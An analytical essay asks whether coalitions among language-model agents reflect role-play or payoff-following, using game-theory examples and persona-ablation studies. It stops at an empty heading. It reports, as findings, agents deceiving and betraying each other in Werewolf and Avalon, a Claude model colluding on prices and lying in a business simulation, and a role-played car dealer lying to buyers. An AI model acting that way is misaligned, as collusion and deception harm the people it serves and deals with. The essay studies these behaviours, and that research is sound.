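# Do factions of language-model agents follow incentives or act out stories?

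## Factions among language-model agents and the two explanations of them

A large language model is a program trained on a vast collection of human writing to continue text. Since about 2023, researchers have put groups of these models into simulated towns, games and markets, where each copy plays a separate inhabitant that talks, trades and votes. Such a group is an agent society if its members share an environment, remember past events and interact over many steps. Alliances form in some of these societies, and some of the alliances end in betrayal. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents deceive, persuade and ally with one another in the party games Werewolf and Avalon, where a few players secretly work against the rest.

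There are two main explanations of why language-model agents group as they do. The role-play account is that their groupings are the expected continuation of the text in their prompts and training data. The strategic account is that agents respond to the payoff from each grouping, so the groupings change when the payoffs change.

### How an agent society runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in ordinary computer code that decides what text goes in and what happens to the text that comes out. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, call this code the harness. One agent's turn goes roughly like this:

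1. The harness assembles a prompt. It begins with the persona prompt, which tells the agent who it is (its name, job, traits, history or loyalties), and adds the rules of the environment and some entries from the agent's memory.
2. It appends an observation: who is in the room, what they just said, how much food is left.
3. The model continues the prompt. Formally, the model is a probability distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) over the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The system draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.
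4. The harness turns the reply into an action, such as a message, a gift or a vote.
5. The environment works out the consequences, other agents observe them, and the harness writes the event into memory, where it can feed a later prompt.

Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 inhabitants that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, added two refinements that many later societies copied. The model periodically condenses an agent's record into broader conclusions, such as that a neighbour is unreliable, and uses them to draft plans. The town is best known for a Valentine's Day party that a user suggested in a prompt. The agents then passed invitations around and turned up.

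An agent's character, its friendships and any stated rewards all reach the model as text in a prompt, which is a large part of why it is hard to tell which of them causes the agent's behavior.

### Coalitions, factions and payoffs

A coalition is a set of agents that act together to get a result they could not get separately, such as three neighbours who pool their money for a lawyer to fight a new road. It may be brief. A faction is a subgroup whose members repeatedly side with one another against, or apart from, others in the same society, such as councillors who vote together on the road, then on a school, then on parking charges.

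*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of open-ended agent societies, tags a coalition as formed when two or more agents explicitly declare an alliance or agreement. It tags repeated acts of support or defence separately, as coalition maintenance. Agents can declare an alliance and never act on it, so declarations alone are weak evidence of factions.

A payoff is what an agent gains or loses from an outcome under the environment's rules, such as points, credits or survival. If two colleagues share a taxi, each one's payoff is the half fare they save. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Driving on the left in Britain is an example, because a driver who switched sides alone would be worse off.

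An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gave pairs of agents a version in which both get 3 if both cooperate and both get 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round, although both players would get more if both cooperated.

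Repeating the game changes this. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, and after every round there is a probability δ of another. Loyalty then has an expected value of 3/(1 − δ), and betrayal now has an expected value of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Loyalty does at least as well whenever δ is one half or more. An alliance can therefore be in both partners' interest while they expect to meet again, but in a round that both know is the last, each does better by betraying the other.

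### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a chat system comes to play a character. A hidden preamble introduces a dialogue and describes one of the speakers. The model continues the text, and the most plausible continuation is what someone who fits that description would be likely to say. The conversation adds to the preamble and sometimes overrides it, so the character changes as the conversation goes on. The model fills in the rest from the characters and plots in its training data, which includes novels, screenplays, biographies and news. For example, a prompt that resembles a love triangle tends to make the model play a rejected lover.

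They described a single agent talking with a user, but their account extends fairly directly to a society of agents. If a persona prompt describes a resentful clerk, the likely continuation includes a quarrel. The quarrel goes into memory, and memory goes into the next prompt, so the model is now continuing a text about two people who have fallen out. Models are good at continuing patterns in their prompts. A grouping that began by chance could harden this way without any agent gaining from it.

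On this view, the agent does not settle on a part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, an agent that betrays its ally on day ten need not have been a traitor on day one. The earlier text was consistent with both a traitor and a loyal friend, and the random sampling of the next few words determined which part the agent played.

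In the role-play account, agents can draw their story from the persona prompt or from the model's training data, and the two sources need different tests. Experimenters can measure the persona prompt's contribution by running the society again with that text removed, reduced or swapped between agents (a persona ablation). Factions that survive its removal do not refute the role-play account, because the model has also been trained on a great deal of text about villages, elections and feuds, and editing the prompt cannot undo that training. To test the influence of training, experimenters have to check whether the model recognises the set-up, or build a situation in which the familiar story and the payoffs favour different actions.

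Project Sid placed up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents took up trades such as farming and guarding, followed collectively adopted tax rules and spread religious ideas between settlements. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the training data probably describes all of these things in abundance, so it is unclear how much the agents drew from it and how much they worked out among themselves.

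In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a formula to separate the persona's influence on an action from the model's. They treat the probability that a character takes action a, given persona c and history h, as proportional to q(a | c, h) × w(a | h). The factor q measures how strongly the persona calls for the action, and w measures how readily the model produces it regardless of persona. They replayed 40 stories with six models released in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and compared the character's action at each consequential choice with the model's default action when the persona was removed. In about three-quarters of these choices, the default was already consistent with the persona. The study tested fictional characters, not members of factions, and the default reflects all of the model's training, including the later stages that make it polite and cautious.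 Still, the result suggests that an action that fits the persona is not necessarily caused by the persona prompt.

The 2023 account is also least secure at those later stages. Shanahan and colleagues limited it to base models, which have learned to predict text and had no further training, and they called the effect of further training unclear. Most agents in current societies run on models that have had a lot of it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the account largely survives. In their view, predicting text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and further training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. As evidence, they describe a test in which they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-sentence about a secret goal. The model completed it with making paperclips,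 a stock example from writing about dangerous AI that its training would not plausibly have rewarded.

They also raise the possibility that the model is simulating a whole story, with its own arc, in which the Assistant is one character. This matters more for societies of agents than for chat. A split between two camps could then be part of the plot, even if no single persona's traits led to it. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour personas explain.

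### The strategic account

In the strategic account, agents choose factions based on their payoffs. The rules in the prompt may state these payoffs directly, for example that a majority may expel a member and those who voted for it share his goods. In other cases agents have to infer them, perhaps by noticing that traders who joined a guild went hungry less often. An agent compares the groups it could join, joins one that benefits it, and leaves when another would benefit it more. A faction therefore lasts as long as its members do better in it than they would outside it.

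*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, treats language in games such as Werewolf as a move that can carry a promise, private information or a lie. On this view, an agent pledges friendship to influence what the other player does next. The survey describes one Werewolf system in which a language model, trained on human text, proposes several actions and a separate program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), picks among them.

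Goal-directed play does not require stories either. Marks and colleagues define agency roughly as having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred states. They note that networks starting from random values have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go with no human games to imitate. They also give an example close to a faction, a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to run a business for maximum profit. The model colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. A price-fixing ring is a coalition in the strict sense, since no seller can keep the price up alone. But the example does not settle whether the model was following incentives or acting out a story, because an instruction to maximise profit also describes a character, and ruthless businessmen are common in fiction.

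One objection to the strategic account is that the agents may not be good enough at strategy. Choosing an ally means predicting what someone else believes and intends. In a benchmark that van Duijn and colleagues review, agents did well at a cooperative cooking game in which everything relevant was in view, but badly at Hanabi, a card game where each move depends on what the partner believes. The best Hanabi agent ran on GPT-4-turbo and reached about half the maximum score, even with added prompts to reason about its partner. GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The strategic account also doesn't require agents to be skilled, because an agent that picks a mediocre ally but switches when the payoffs change is still following incentives.

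The two explanations are hard to separate because they overlap. An agent playing a schemer would be expected to join whichever faction benefits it most, which is also what an agent following incentives would do. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) suggests that self-interested play may itself reflect stories about people maximising their own gain in a largely English-language training corpus. In that study, prompts in Vietnamese drew the most unconditional cooperation. The link to the training text is an untested interpretation, but if it is right, agents may have learned to follow incentives from stories. The more useful question is then whether the factions change when the payoffs change and the characters stay the same.

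### One betrayal, read twice

An invented society has three villagers, Petra, Col and Wim. Petra's persona prompt describes her as a charming, ambitious harbour clerk whose father lost everything to Col's family. Under the rules, a majority may expel one villager on day ten, the last day, and those who voted for the expulsion share the victim's grain equally. Col has twelve sacks and Wim has three.

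On day nine Petra writes to Col, "Wim goes tomorrow. You have my vote." Col answers, "Then we both eat this winter." On day ten Col and Wim vote to expel each other. Petra votes last, against Col, and posts to the village, "He should have counted his friends as carefully as his grain."

On the strategic reading, Petra broke her promise to Col because she gained more by breaking it. Keeping it would have brought her half of Wim's three sacks, or 1.5, while breaking it brought her half of Col's twelve, or 6. Col could not retaliate because there was no day eleven. The promise, made on day nine, had kept him from looking for another ally.

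The role-play reading explains the betrayal without calculating payoffs. The prompt supplied a grudge and an ambitious woman, and a reader of novels expects someone to act on the grudge. Betrayals in fiction tend to come near the end, which is also when the payoffs favour this one. Petra's parting line fits both readings too, since it is a remark about grain and also the sort of thing a villain says. The two accounts are observationally equivalent here, meaning that they predict the same behaviour, so a longer transcript of the same kind would not distinguish them. Telling them apart would require running the village again with the grudge or the grain payoffs changed.

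### Why the answer matters

Social scientists have begun to use agent societies to test institutions. Researchers have used AgentSociety, a simulation with more than 10,000 agents, to study polarisation and universal basic income. They usually change one rule of the simulated world and measure what happens to the population over many runs. The results are evidence about the rule only if the agents respond to what the rule does. If the agents act out what people have written about basic income, the results reflect that writing.

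Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a single consumer graphics card and compared them with human experiments. In a game where players choose how much to pay into a shared pot, eight of eleven models came close to human contributions in the first round, but none matched them at the end. This gives some reason for worry, because institutions have most of their effect after the first round. He also allows that agents may follow neither the payoffs nor a remembered script and simply fail to respond to the situation, a possibility neither explanation covers. Models that fit on one graphics card are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

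The question also matters for agents that do real work. The motive may make little difference to the people affected. Shanahan and colleagues remark that someone tricked into sending real money would find little consolation in the fact that the agent was only playing a role. But the motive matters a good deal to anyone trying to predict or prevent the behaviour. If sales agents collude because their prompts read like the opening of a story about a cartel, rewriting their personas may be enough to stop them. A rewrite will not stop them for long if they collude because they gain from it, so the operator has to change what they gain.

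Some groupings don't clearly fit either explanation. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports on groups of 9 to 25 agents, built from up to five families of open-weight models, that all had the same group objective. When the experimenters told agents which model family they and their peers belonged to, their interactions split along those labels, even though the agents had no persona and no explicit reward for forming groups. Companies increasingly mix models from several providers in one system, where even a message header can reveal these labels to the agents. Removing the label from the header should prevent the split if the label alone causes it, but agents may still group by family if they work better that way and have detected this.

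## What each explanation predicts, and when the predictions differ

An experiment can distinguish between the two explanations only if they predict different groupings. The role-play explanation predicts the alliances a reader would expect from the characters and setting in the text. The strategic explanation's prediction is harder to work out, because whether an alliance holds depends on what each member could get elsewhere.

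### Coalition value and stability

Game theorists assign every possible coalition a value, the total payoff its members can secure by acting together. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) apply this to language-model agents in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* and assume that members share the value equally.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, can group themselves however they like, and each group splits its earnings equally. A and B together earn 12, C paired with either of them earns 8, all three together earn 12, and an agent alone earns 0. If A and B pair up, they get 6 each. The members of any other pair get 4 each. All three together also get 4 each, because C adds nothing to what A and B can earn but takes a third of it.

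A grouping is stable if no set of agents would all gain by leaving it together. AB, in which A and B pair up and C is alone, is stable. Either A or B would drop from 6 to 4 by leaving to join C, and both would drop to 4 by letting C in. C would welcome almost any change but can't make one without A or B. Every other grouping is unstable because A and B get at most 4 in it and could both get 6 by leaving together. The strategic account therefore predicts AB.

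When coalition members share equally, the same reasoning works for larger groups. The coalition that gives each member the most will stay together, since none of its members can do better elsewhere. Repeating the search among the remaining agents produces a stable grouping for everyone, and if there are no ties, it is the only stable grouping.

The prediction depends on the rules for joining. Guo and colleagues mostly use a different standard, Nash stability, under which no single agent would prefer to move to another group, whether or not that group would accept it. The pair AB is not Nash stable, because C would gain 4 by joining. Only the group of all three is, since an agent that left would be alone and get nothing. So incentives favour a pair if A and B can refuse C, but all three end up together if they can't. An experimenter has to settle the entry rule before claiming that agents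 ignored their incentives. The rest of the example assumes that members can refuse newcomers.

### One example in four versions

The agents can also be given personas in which A and B are old friends and C is a newcomer neither of them knows. Someone who read only the personas, not the payoffs, would expect A and B to side together. The role-play account predicts AB too, so if AB forms, the result favours neither explanation.

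The two explanations probably often predict the same behavior, a problem called observational equivalence. In most of the choices that Zhang and colleagues studied, the model would have acted in character even without the persona. The same problem is central to a dispute over the naming game, a well-known experiment in which players earn a reward for using the same name. A model could reach agreement by responding to the reward or by recalling how the experiment usually ends.

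To make the predictions differ, the experimenter swaps the values of AB and AC but keeps the personas the same. AB is now worth 8 and AC is worth 12. A and C would get 6 each by forming AC, so the strategic account predicts AC. The role-play account still predicts AB, because A and B are still old friends.

The experimenter can also leave the payoffs alone and rewrite the personas so that A's old friend is C. Now the role-play account predicts AC and the strategic account predicts AB.

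| Version | Most valuable pair | Old friends | Strategic account | Role-play account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A and B | A and B | AB | AB |
| Values exchanged | A and C | A and B | AC | AB |
| Friendship swapped | A and B | A and C | AB | AC |
| Both changed | A and C | A and C | AC | AC |

When both are changed, the two accounts again predict the same choice, but this version reveals habits that neither account covers. An agent that always picks the first name on a list would choose B in all four versions. Anyone who had run only the original and the version with exchanged values would mistake this for loyalty to a friend.

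In every version, B and C each get at least as much with A as with each other, so A's choice largely decides which pair forms. We can therefore study the whole example through that one decision.

### Weighing payoffs against story

Real agents may well respond to both. They also vary from run to run. A simple mixed model allows for both facts:

log-odds that A picks B over C = b × (payoff difference) + s × (story difference)

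The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the probability that A picks B divided by the probability that A picks C, so zero means A is equally likely to pick either. The payoff difference is what A would get with B minus what it would get with C, which is +2 in the original version and −2 after the values are swapped. The story difference is +1 if A's old friend is B and −1 if it is C. The weights b and s measure how strongly A responds to the payoff difference and the story difference, respectively, and a weight is zero if A ignores that difference.

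Take some invented data. A picks B in 95% of runs of the original and in 80% of runs with the values exchanged. Those are odds of 19 to 1 and 4 to 1, with logarithms of 2.94 and 1.39, so:

2b + s = 2.94

−2b + s = 1.39

Adding the equations gives s ≈ 2.17, and subtracting them gives b ≈ 0.39.

We need the second equation to separate b from s, because the original version determines only 2b + s. The values b = 0 and s = 2.94 fit it exactly as well as b = 1.47 and s = 0. More runs of the original version would measure 2b + s more precisely but leave b and s as uncertain as before.

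This agent seems to respond to both the story and the payoff, so the question is how much weight it gives each. It stays with its friend 80% of the time when that costs it money, which looks like role-play. But exchanging the values also cut the odds of choosing B nearly fivefold, which would not happen if the agent were only role-playing. The ratio s/b, about 5.6, is how many more points C must offer A than B does before A is equally likely to choose either. With AB worth 8, AC would have to be worth about 19.

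That value of s applies only to one friendship and one model. If the personas made A and B sisters, s would probably rise, and the same agent would look more like a role-player. An experimenter could make agents appear to role-play by pairing a strong story with small payoffs, or to follow incentives by pairing a weak story with large payoffs. A claim that agents "mostly" role-play therefore means little unless we know how strong the story was and how large the payoffs were.

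Two weights will always fit two percentages, so these data don't test the model. The other versions test it, because the model predicts that A will pick B in 20% of runs with the friendship swapped and in 5% with both changed. If A picked B in 30% of runs with both changed, the model would need a constant term for some habit of picking B. With 20 runs of each version, 95% and 80% are 19 runs and 16 runs, and chance could easily produce that gap even if payoffs had no effect.

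Sometimes the payoffs favour neither partner. If AB and AC are both worth 10, A gets 5 either way and both pairings are stable. The mixed model predicts that A will pick B in about 90% of runs, but an agent that cared only about payoffs could do the same, using the friendship to break the tie. Many games have several equilibria, and in these a story can decide the outcome without anyone giving up a payoff. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) reports that persona wording alone changed which equilibrium agents reached while the payoffs stayed fixed. That is good evidence that personas matter, but on its own it doesn't show that agents gave up any payoff for them.

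The story term may also need splitting, because a persona is only part of the story that an agent receives. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) varied both the persona and the narrative of the task for three models. The narrative explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how often agents read, talked and ran tests as the persona did. A classifier given only the behaviour identified the narrative almost every time, but the persona in only 25% to 41% of cases. The paper argues that these patterns are not strategic adaptations, and reports that they were the same across the three models. That agreement is weak support for the argument, since three models that each chose the most useful action would agree too. The study also measured how agents gathered information, not how they chose allies. Still, the result is a reason to give the setting a separate weight. Three agents at a royal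 court might split differently from the same three on a farm, even with the same personas and payoffs, and an experiment that varied only the personas would not detect the difference.

### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which grouping is stable, so it is a weaker test of whether agents respond to incentives than it may seem. If all the values in the example go up tenfold, A gets 60 with B and 40 with C, but every comparison comes out as before.

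Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives the general result for games in which players choose at the same time. A player's best response is the choice that gives the highest payoff, given what the others do. Multiplying all of that player's payoffs by five doesn't change which choice is best, and neither does adding a fixed sum that the player's own choice cannot affect. Because the best responses stay the same, so do the Nash equilibria. Tewolde proves that, among transformations that act on each payoff separately, only combinations of these two operations preserve the equilibria of every game.

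But a noisy chooser does not always take the best option. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes the standard way to model one, the logit rule. The chance of picking the better option rises smoothly with λ times the payoff difference, where λ is the chooser's precision, so the more payoff a mistake loses, the rarer it is. Multiplying the payoffs by ten therefore has the same effect as making the chooser ten times as precise.

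The mixed model has the same form, with b in place of λ. Swapping the payoffs to favour C and multiplying them by ten makes the payoff difference −20 and the log-odds about −5.6, so A picks its friend B in fewer than 1% of runs instead of 80%. If the original payoffs are instead divided by ten, A picks B in about 90% of runs when they favour B and about 89% when they favour C. The equilibria are identical at all three scales, yet the agent would appear to follow only its payoffs at the largest scale and only its friendship at the smallest.

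This movement can be reasonable, because the points grew and the value of the friendship didn't. An agent that valued the friendship at a fixed 5.6 points would have good reason to keep it when leaving gained 2 points and to drop it when leaving gained 20. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that theory predicts no change only if an agent cares about nothing but its stated payoffs. They found that pure rescaling shifted cooperation in all five commercial models they tested, often in opposite directions.

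The calculation also assumes that b stays the same as the numbers grow, which may be false. A chooser might judge a gap of 20 against stakes of 60 much as it judges a gap of 2 against stakes of 6. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) tested the logit rule's predictions about larger payoffs in laboratory games and found little support for them. Any result from rescaling is therefore hard to interpret. Exchanging the values is a better test because it changes which partner pays more.

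### When the role is a strategist

So far, A's persona has implied a particular partner, but if A is a schemer, it implies a way of choosing one. The role-play account, too, then predicts AC after the values are exchanged.

Shanahan and colleagues give the example of an agent playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To stay in character, the agent has to lie to each buyer about what that buyer doesn't know. This is strategic behaviour by any ordinary standard, and it comes entirely from playing the part. They conclude that once an agent's words have real effects, the difference between pretending to act for itself and really doing so looks "a little moot".

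In sociology, role theory explains much of human behaviour by the expectations attached to social roles such as parent, teacher or leader. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) applies a similar idea, from the political scientists March and Olsen, to language-model agents. The system prompts the model to describe the kind of situation it is in, then the kind of person it is, and then what such a person would do there. It adds relevant memories to the prompt and uses the last answer as the agent's action. An agent playing an old friend in a village would side with B, while one playing a commodities trader on an exchange would take the better offer, which requires comparing the offers.

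*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats such decision procedures as learned patterns that can vary between situations and between people. If that is right, calculating payoffs could itself be part of a role, something that a certain kind of person does in a certain kind of situation.

Roles can also create incentives. A group that had a leader last week expects that agent to lead this week, and may punish anyone who steps out of character. When A makes its first choice, its friendship with B is only a line in a prompt. After fifty days among agents that remember past choices, B may retaliate if A leaves, and onlookers may decide that A is a poor ally. A then has an incentive to stay loyal, even if the points for each coalition are unchanged. This makes the two explanations harder to separate in long-running societies than in short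 games. An experimenter can separate them more easily by studying an agent's first choices, or choices that the other agents cannot observe.

How an agent learned to do something is a separate question from what it is responding to now. Even if a model follows payoffs only because it has read about politicians who do, it can still be responding to those payoffs, just as a chess player who learned from books of old games still plays to win.

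The objection suggests a further experiment that estimates b separately for each persona. If A switches to C readily when it plays a schemer, but hardly ever when it plays a monk or has no persona, its response to payoffs is part of the performance. If b is about the same in all three cases, the responsiveness comes from the model or the situation.

### Agents that try and fail

An agent can also act strategically but choose poorly. Guo and colleagues tested six agents, built on three models from 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B), that had to form coalitions to answer questions. They estimated how far apart two coalitions' payoffs had to be before an agent reliably chose the better one. The gap was about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, but some coalitions' payoffs differed by only 0.08. Under the logit rule, GPT-4 would choose the better of two coalitions with a 0.08 gap only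 about 63% of the time.

An experimenter who changed payoffs by less than an agent's margin of error might see almost no response and wrongly conclude that the agent was following a script. Guo and colleagues did not test newer models, which probably have smaller margins.

When the researchers only asked agents for their preferences, 41.8% of episodes ended in a Nash-stable grouping, compared with 28.3% for groupings drawn at random. With a prompt that led agents through each coalition's skills, likely performance and coordination costs, the figure rose to 73.2%. The gain suggests that the agents had lacked skill at this reasoning, but the prompt also told them to decide by their expected share, so part of the gain may come from giving them a goal.

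Stability is poor evidence of strategy. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent that consistently prefers the worse coalition still helps produce a stable outcome, because it doesn't keep switching coalitions. A long-lived faction could consist of agents that all made the same mistake and stuck to it.

If the strategic account can explain every odd choice as an error, no choice can count against it. Goeree and colleagues discuss this criticism of models with noisy choice, which can fit any behaviour in a single game if the errors are unrestricted. They reply that ordinary assumptions about errors rule out a great deal. For example, if the errors are independent and come from the same distribution for every option, an agent must choose the better of two options at least half the time. Using the same model across several treatments restricts it further.

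In the invented data, A picked B in 80% of runs when C offered the higher payoff. Unbiased errors cannot make A pick the worse option more than half the time, so we can reject the explanation that A was purely strategic but made mistakes, and conclude that A was biased towards B in particular.

The role-play account needs a similar constraint, because a critic can nearly always think of a character who would have done what the agent did. One remedy is to have people read the personas and the setting, but not the payoffs, and write down which pair they expect before the society is run.

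### Does the grouping move with the payoffs?

The practical reply to these objections is to set aside what the agent is and test whether its groupings follow the payoffs. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives this reply a formal basis by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it. A rock can block a pipe neatly if it happens to be the right size, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. In the original version of the example, A's alliance with B could be like the firm's price or like the rock. Exchanging the values, like widening the pipe, tests whether the alliance adapts.

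The test assumes that the agent knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes an agent can take into account when settling its policy from changes made afterwards without its knowledge. If the experimenters edit the payoffs in the simulation's code but leave the old figures in the prompt, even a perfectly strategic A will stay with B at first. It may switch later, once its memory contains enough lower-than-expected payoffs. A's staying with B is therefore informative only if A had the new payoffs, could work out what they implied and cared about the points.

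If A never leaves B whatever the payoffs, the loyalty may still have a strategic origin, because training may have rewarded models for keeping promises. The test would find no strategy in A, but it does not examine the training that produced A. A thermostat has a similar history. If its heater starts cooling the room, the thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, and the thermostat alone as a mere device. A language model's internal settings are also usually frozen after training, though unlike a thermostat it can respond to a change that someone describes to it in words.

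Even when the grouping does change, the model may be pursuing points or performing a character who pursues them. Varying the persona helps narrow this down. The weight s is also ambiguous. An agent that in some sense values B's friendship, and gives up points for it as a person might, would make the same choices as an agent continuing a story about two friends, so changing how many points the coalitions earn will not distinguish them.

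The test also becomes less precise as societies grow. Three agents can divide into groups in 5 ways, six agents in 203 and ten agents in 115,975. Few large simulations state what agents would gain from each grouping, and the agents have to guess. Nobody is likely to calculate the stable grouping for a town of a thousand agents and check whether it formed. But the strategic account still predicts which way factions should shift when incentives change. If the experimenters double what farmers gain by trading with fishermen and leave every biography unchanged, more farmers should side with fishermen, including farmers whose personas give them no reason to.

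## Experiments that remove or change the persona

If agents group as they do because of their persona prompts, changing the prompts should change the groups. Persona ablation is therefore the most direct test of that part of the role-play account. It is fairly easy to run, since the experimenter only edits text, but the result is harder to interpret. A persona prompt usually combines an identity, some relationships, a goal and a tone, and an edit aimed at one often changes the others.

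### Ways to change a persona

In the invented village, Petra's persona included ambition and a grudge against Col's family, and expelling Col also brought her more grain than expelling Wim.

The simplest experiment is to delete Petra's persona. If she then votes against Wim instead of Col, something in the persona affected her vote, but it could have been the grudge, the ambition or just having a character. If she still votes against Col, she didn't need the persona, though she could still be acting out a story from the model's training data.

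A milder edit keeps the label "harbour clerk" and drops the rest of the persona. Comparing this version with the full persona shows the effect of the details, and comparing it with no persona shows the effect of the label. Labels can have large effects. In the mixed groups described earlier, agents with no other persona split by model family name.

The experimenter can also swap personas between seats. If Col and Wim exchange family histories, Petra's grudge shifts to Wim while Col still has the most grain, so the incentive and story accounts predict different votes, as they did when A's old friend became C. Unlike deleting personas, swapping them doesn't make anyone's prompt shorter or blander.

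Another option is to replace Petra's grudge with an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as her love of sea shanties. This tests whether having any character at all changes how agents behave. A placebo change keeps the content and alters only the presentation, for example by turning a paragraph into a bullet list. Neither incentives nor stories would explain why Petra's vote changed when her grudge was moved into a bullet point, so any effect of the placebo shows how much behaviour changes for other reasons.

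### A climate game with and without personas

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad removed personas from a four-player game about environmental policy. An industrialist chooses whether to pollute, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign, and a citizen whether to buy cheap products or green ones. The study concentrates on two of the 16 possible joint actions. In the Green Transition, all four players take the environmental option, and in the Tragedy of the Commons, none does.

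The game had 53 scenarios, each with its own payoffs and a matching story. In 41 of them, the Green Transition is a Nash equilibrium and the Tragedy is not. In the other 12, the reverse is true.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad then varied whether the agents had a short description of their identity and motives, and whether they saw a table of payoffs for all 16 joint actions or had to guess the payoffs from the story. Copies of one model played all four roles, and each chose once without seeing the others' choices. Each model ran every scenario five times in each condition, for a total of 205 runs of the green scenarios and 60 of the tragedy scenarios per condition. The models, all small by current standards, were Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion.

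With personas, every model reached equilibrium in close to none of the tragedy runs, even with the full payoff table in the prompt. Deleting the personas while the payoffs stayed hidden made no difference. Only when the personas were gone and the payoffs were visible did the rate rise, and only for the two Qwen models. These are the equilibrium rates without personas:

| Model | Tragedy scenarios, payoffs shown | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown |
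|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |

The paper's introduction attributes the larger Qwen model's fall from 96.1% to 16.6% to the combination of removing personas and showing payoffs. But the runs that produced the 96.1% already had no personas, so the fall measures the effect of showing the payoffs.

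Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress payoff-following. The tragedy results support this for the Qwen models. When the payoffs were visible, deleting the personas raised the larger model's rate of payoff-following from near zero to 90%, a difference far too big to be due to chance in 60 runs. It is less clear how much these results bear on the role-play account.

One difficulty is that the equilibrium rate depends on four agents at once. The Tragedy needs an activist who doesn't campaign. If the personas only made the activist campaign every time, the Tragedy rate would be zero even if the industrialist, the government and the citizen all followed their payoffs perfectly. The dependence on four agents also makes the fall to 16.6% look larger than the change in each agent's behavior. If the Green Transition was the only equilibrium the agents reached, and each agent was equally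 and independently likely to go green, then each agent's rate fell from about 99% to about 64%, because 0.64 to the fourth power is about 0.17.

That fall also casts some doubt on the claim that the larger Qwen model followed payoffs once its persona was removed. An agent that followed payoffs should do fairly well in both kinds of scenario, but this one reached equilibrium in 90% of runs in one kind and 16.6% in the other. The green equilibrium may have required more trust, since going green might benefit an agent only if the others do too, and the agents had no way to make promises. Alternatively, the model may have picked the selfish-sounding options regardless of their payoffs. The rate at which each role chose each option in each kind of scenario would help distinguish these explanations.

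The agents without personas still had role names, and the prompt told them to act strategically. So the experiment compared agents given a stakeholder description with agents given a role name and that instruction. A model told to act strategically may be playing the part of a strategist.

Another problem is that the personas favoured the socially approved outcome. Llama and Mistral never reached the Tragedy in any condition, and the Qwen models almost never did without personas when the payoffs were hidden. The agents apparently didn't need a persona to avoid it. The politeness and caution that models learn in training could explain their choices just as well as the personas could. A better test would include a persona that calls for the unpopular choice, such as an industrialist who despises regulation, in a scenario where going green has the higher payoff. If agents still followed that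 persona, their trained politeness and caution could not be the reason.

The study also tried seven versions of the persona text in each scenario. These produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 distinct outcomes per scenario, and in some cases five. But some versions changed the content as well as the wording, for example by making the role more forceful or telling the agents to put payoffs first. Some of the variation must also come from random sampling. Manoranjan and Gaikwad found no significant difference in variability between model families, but that comparison doesn't measure how much outcomes would vary if the wording stayed the same.

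I think the result is decent evidence that a persona can stop some small models from using payoff information they would otherwise use. It is weak evidence about factions, because agents cannot form, keep or break an alliance in a single round with no messages.

### The same persona in a different format

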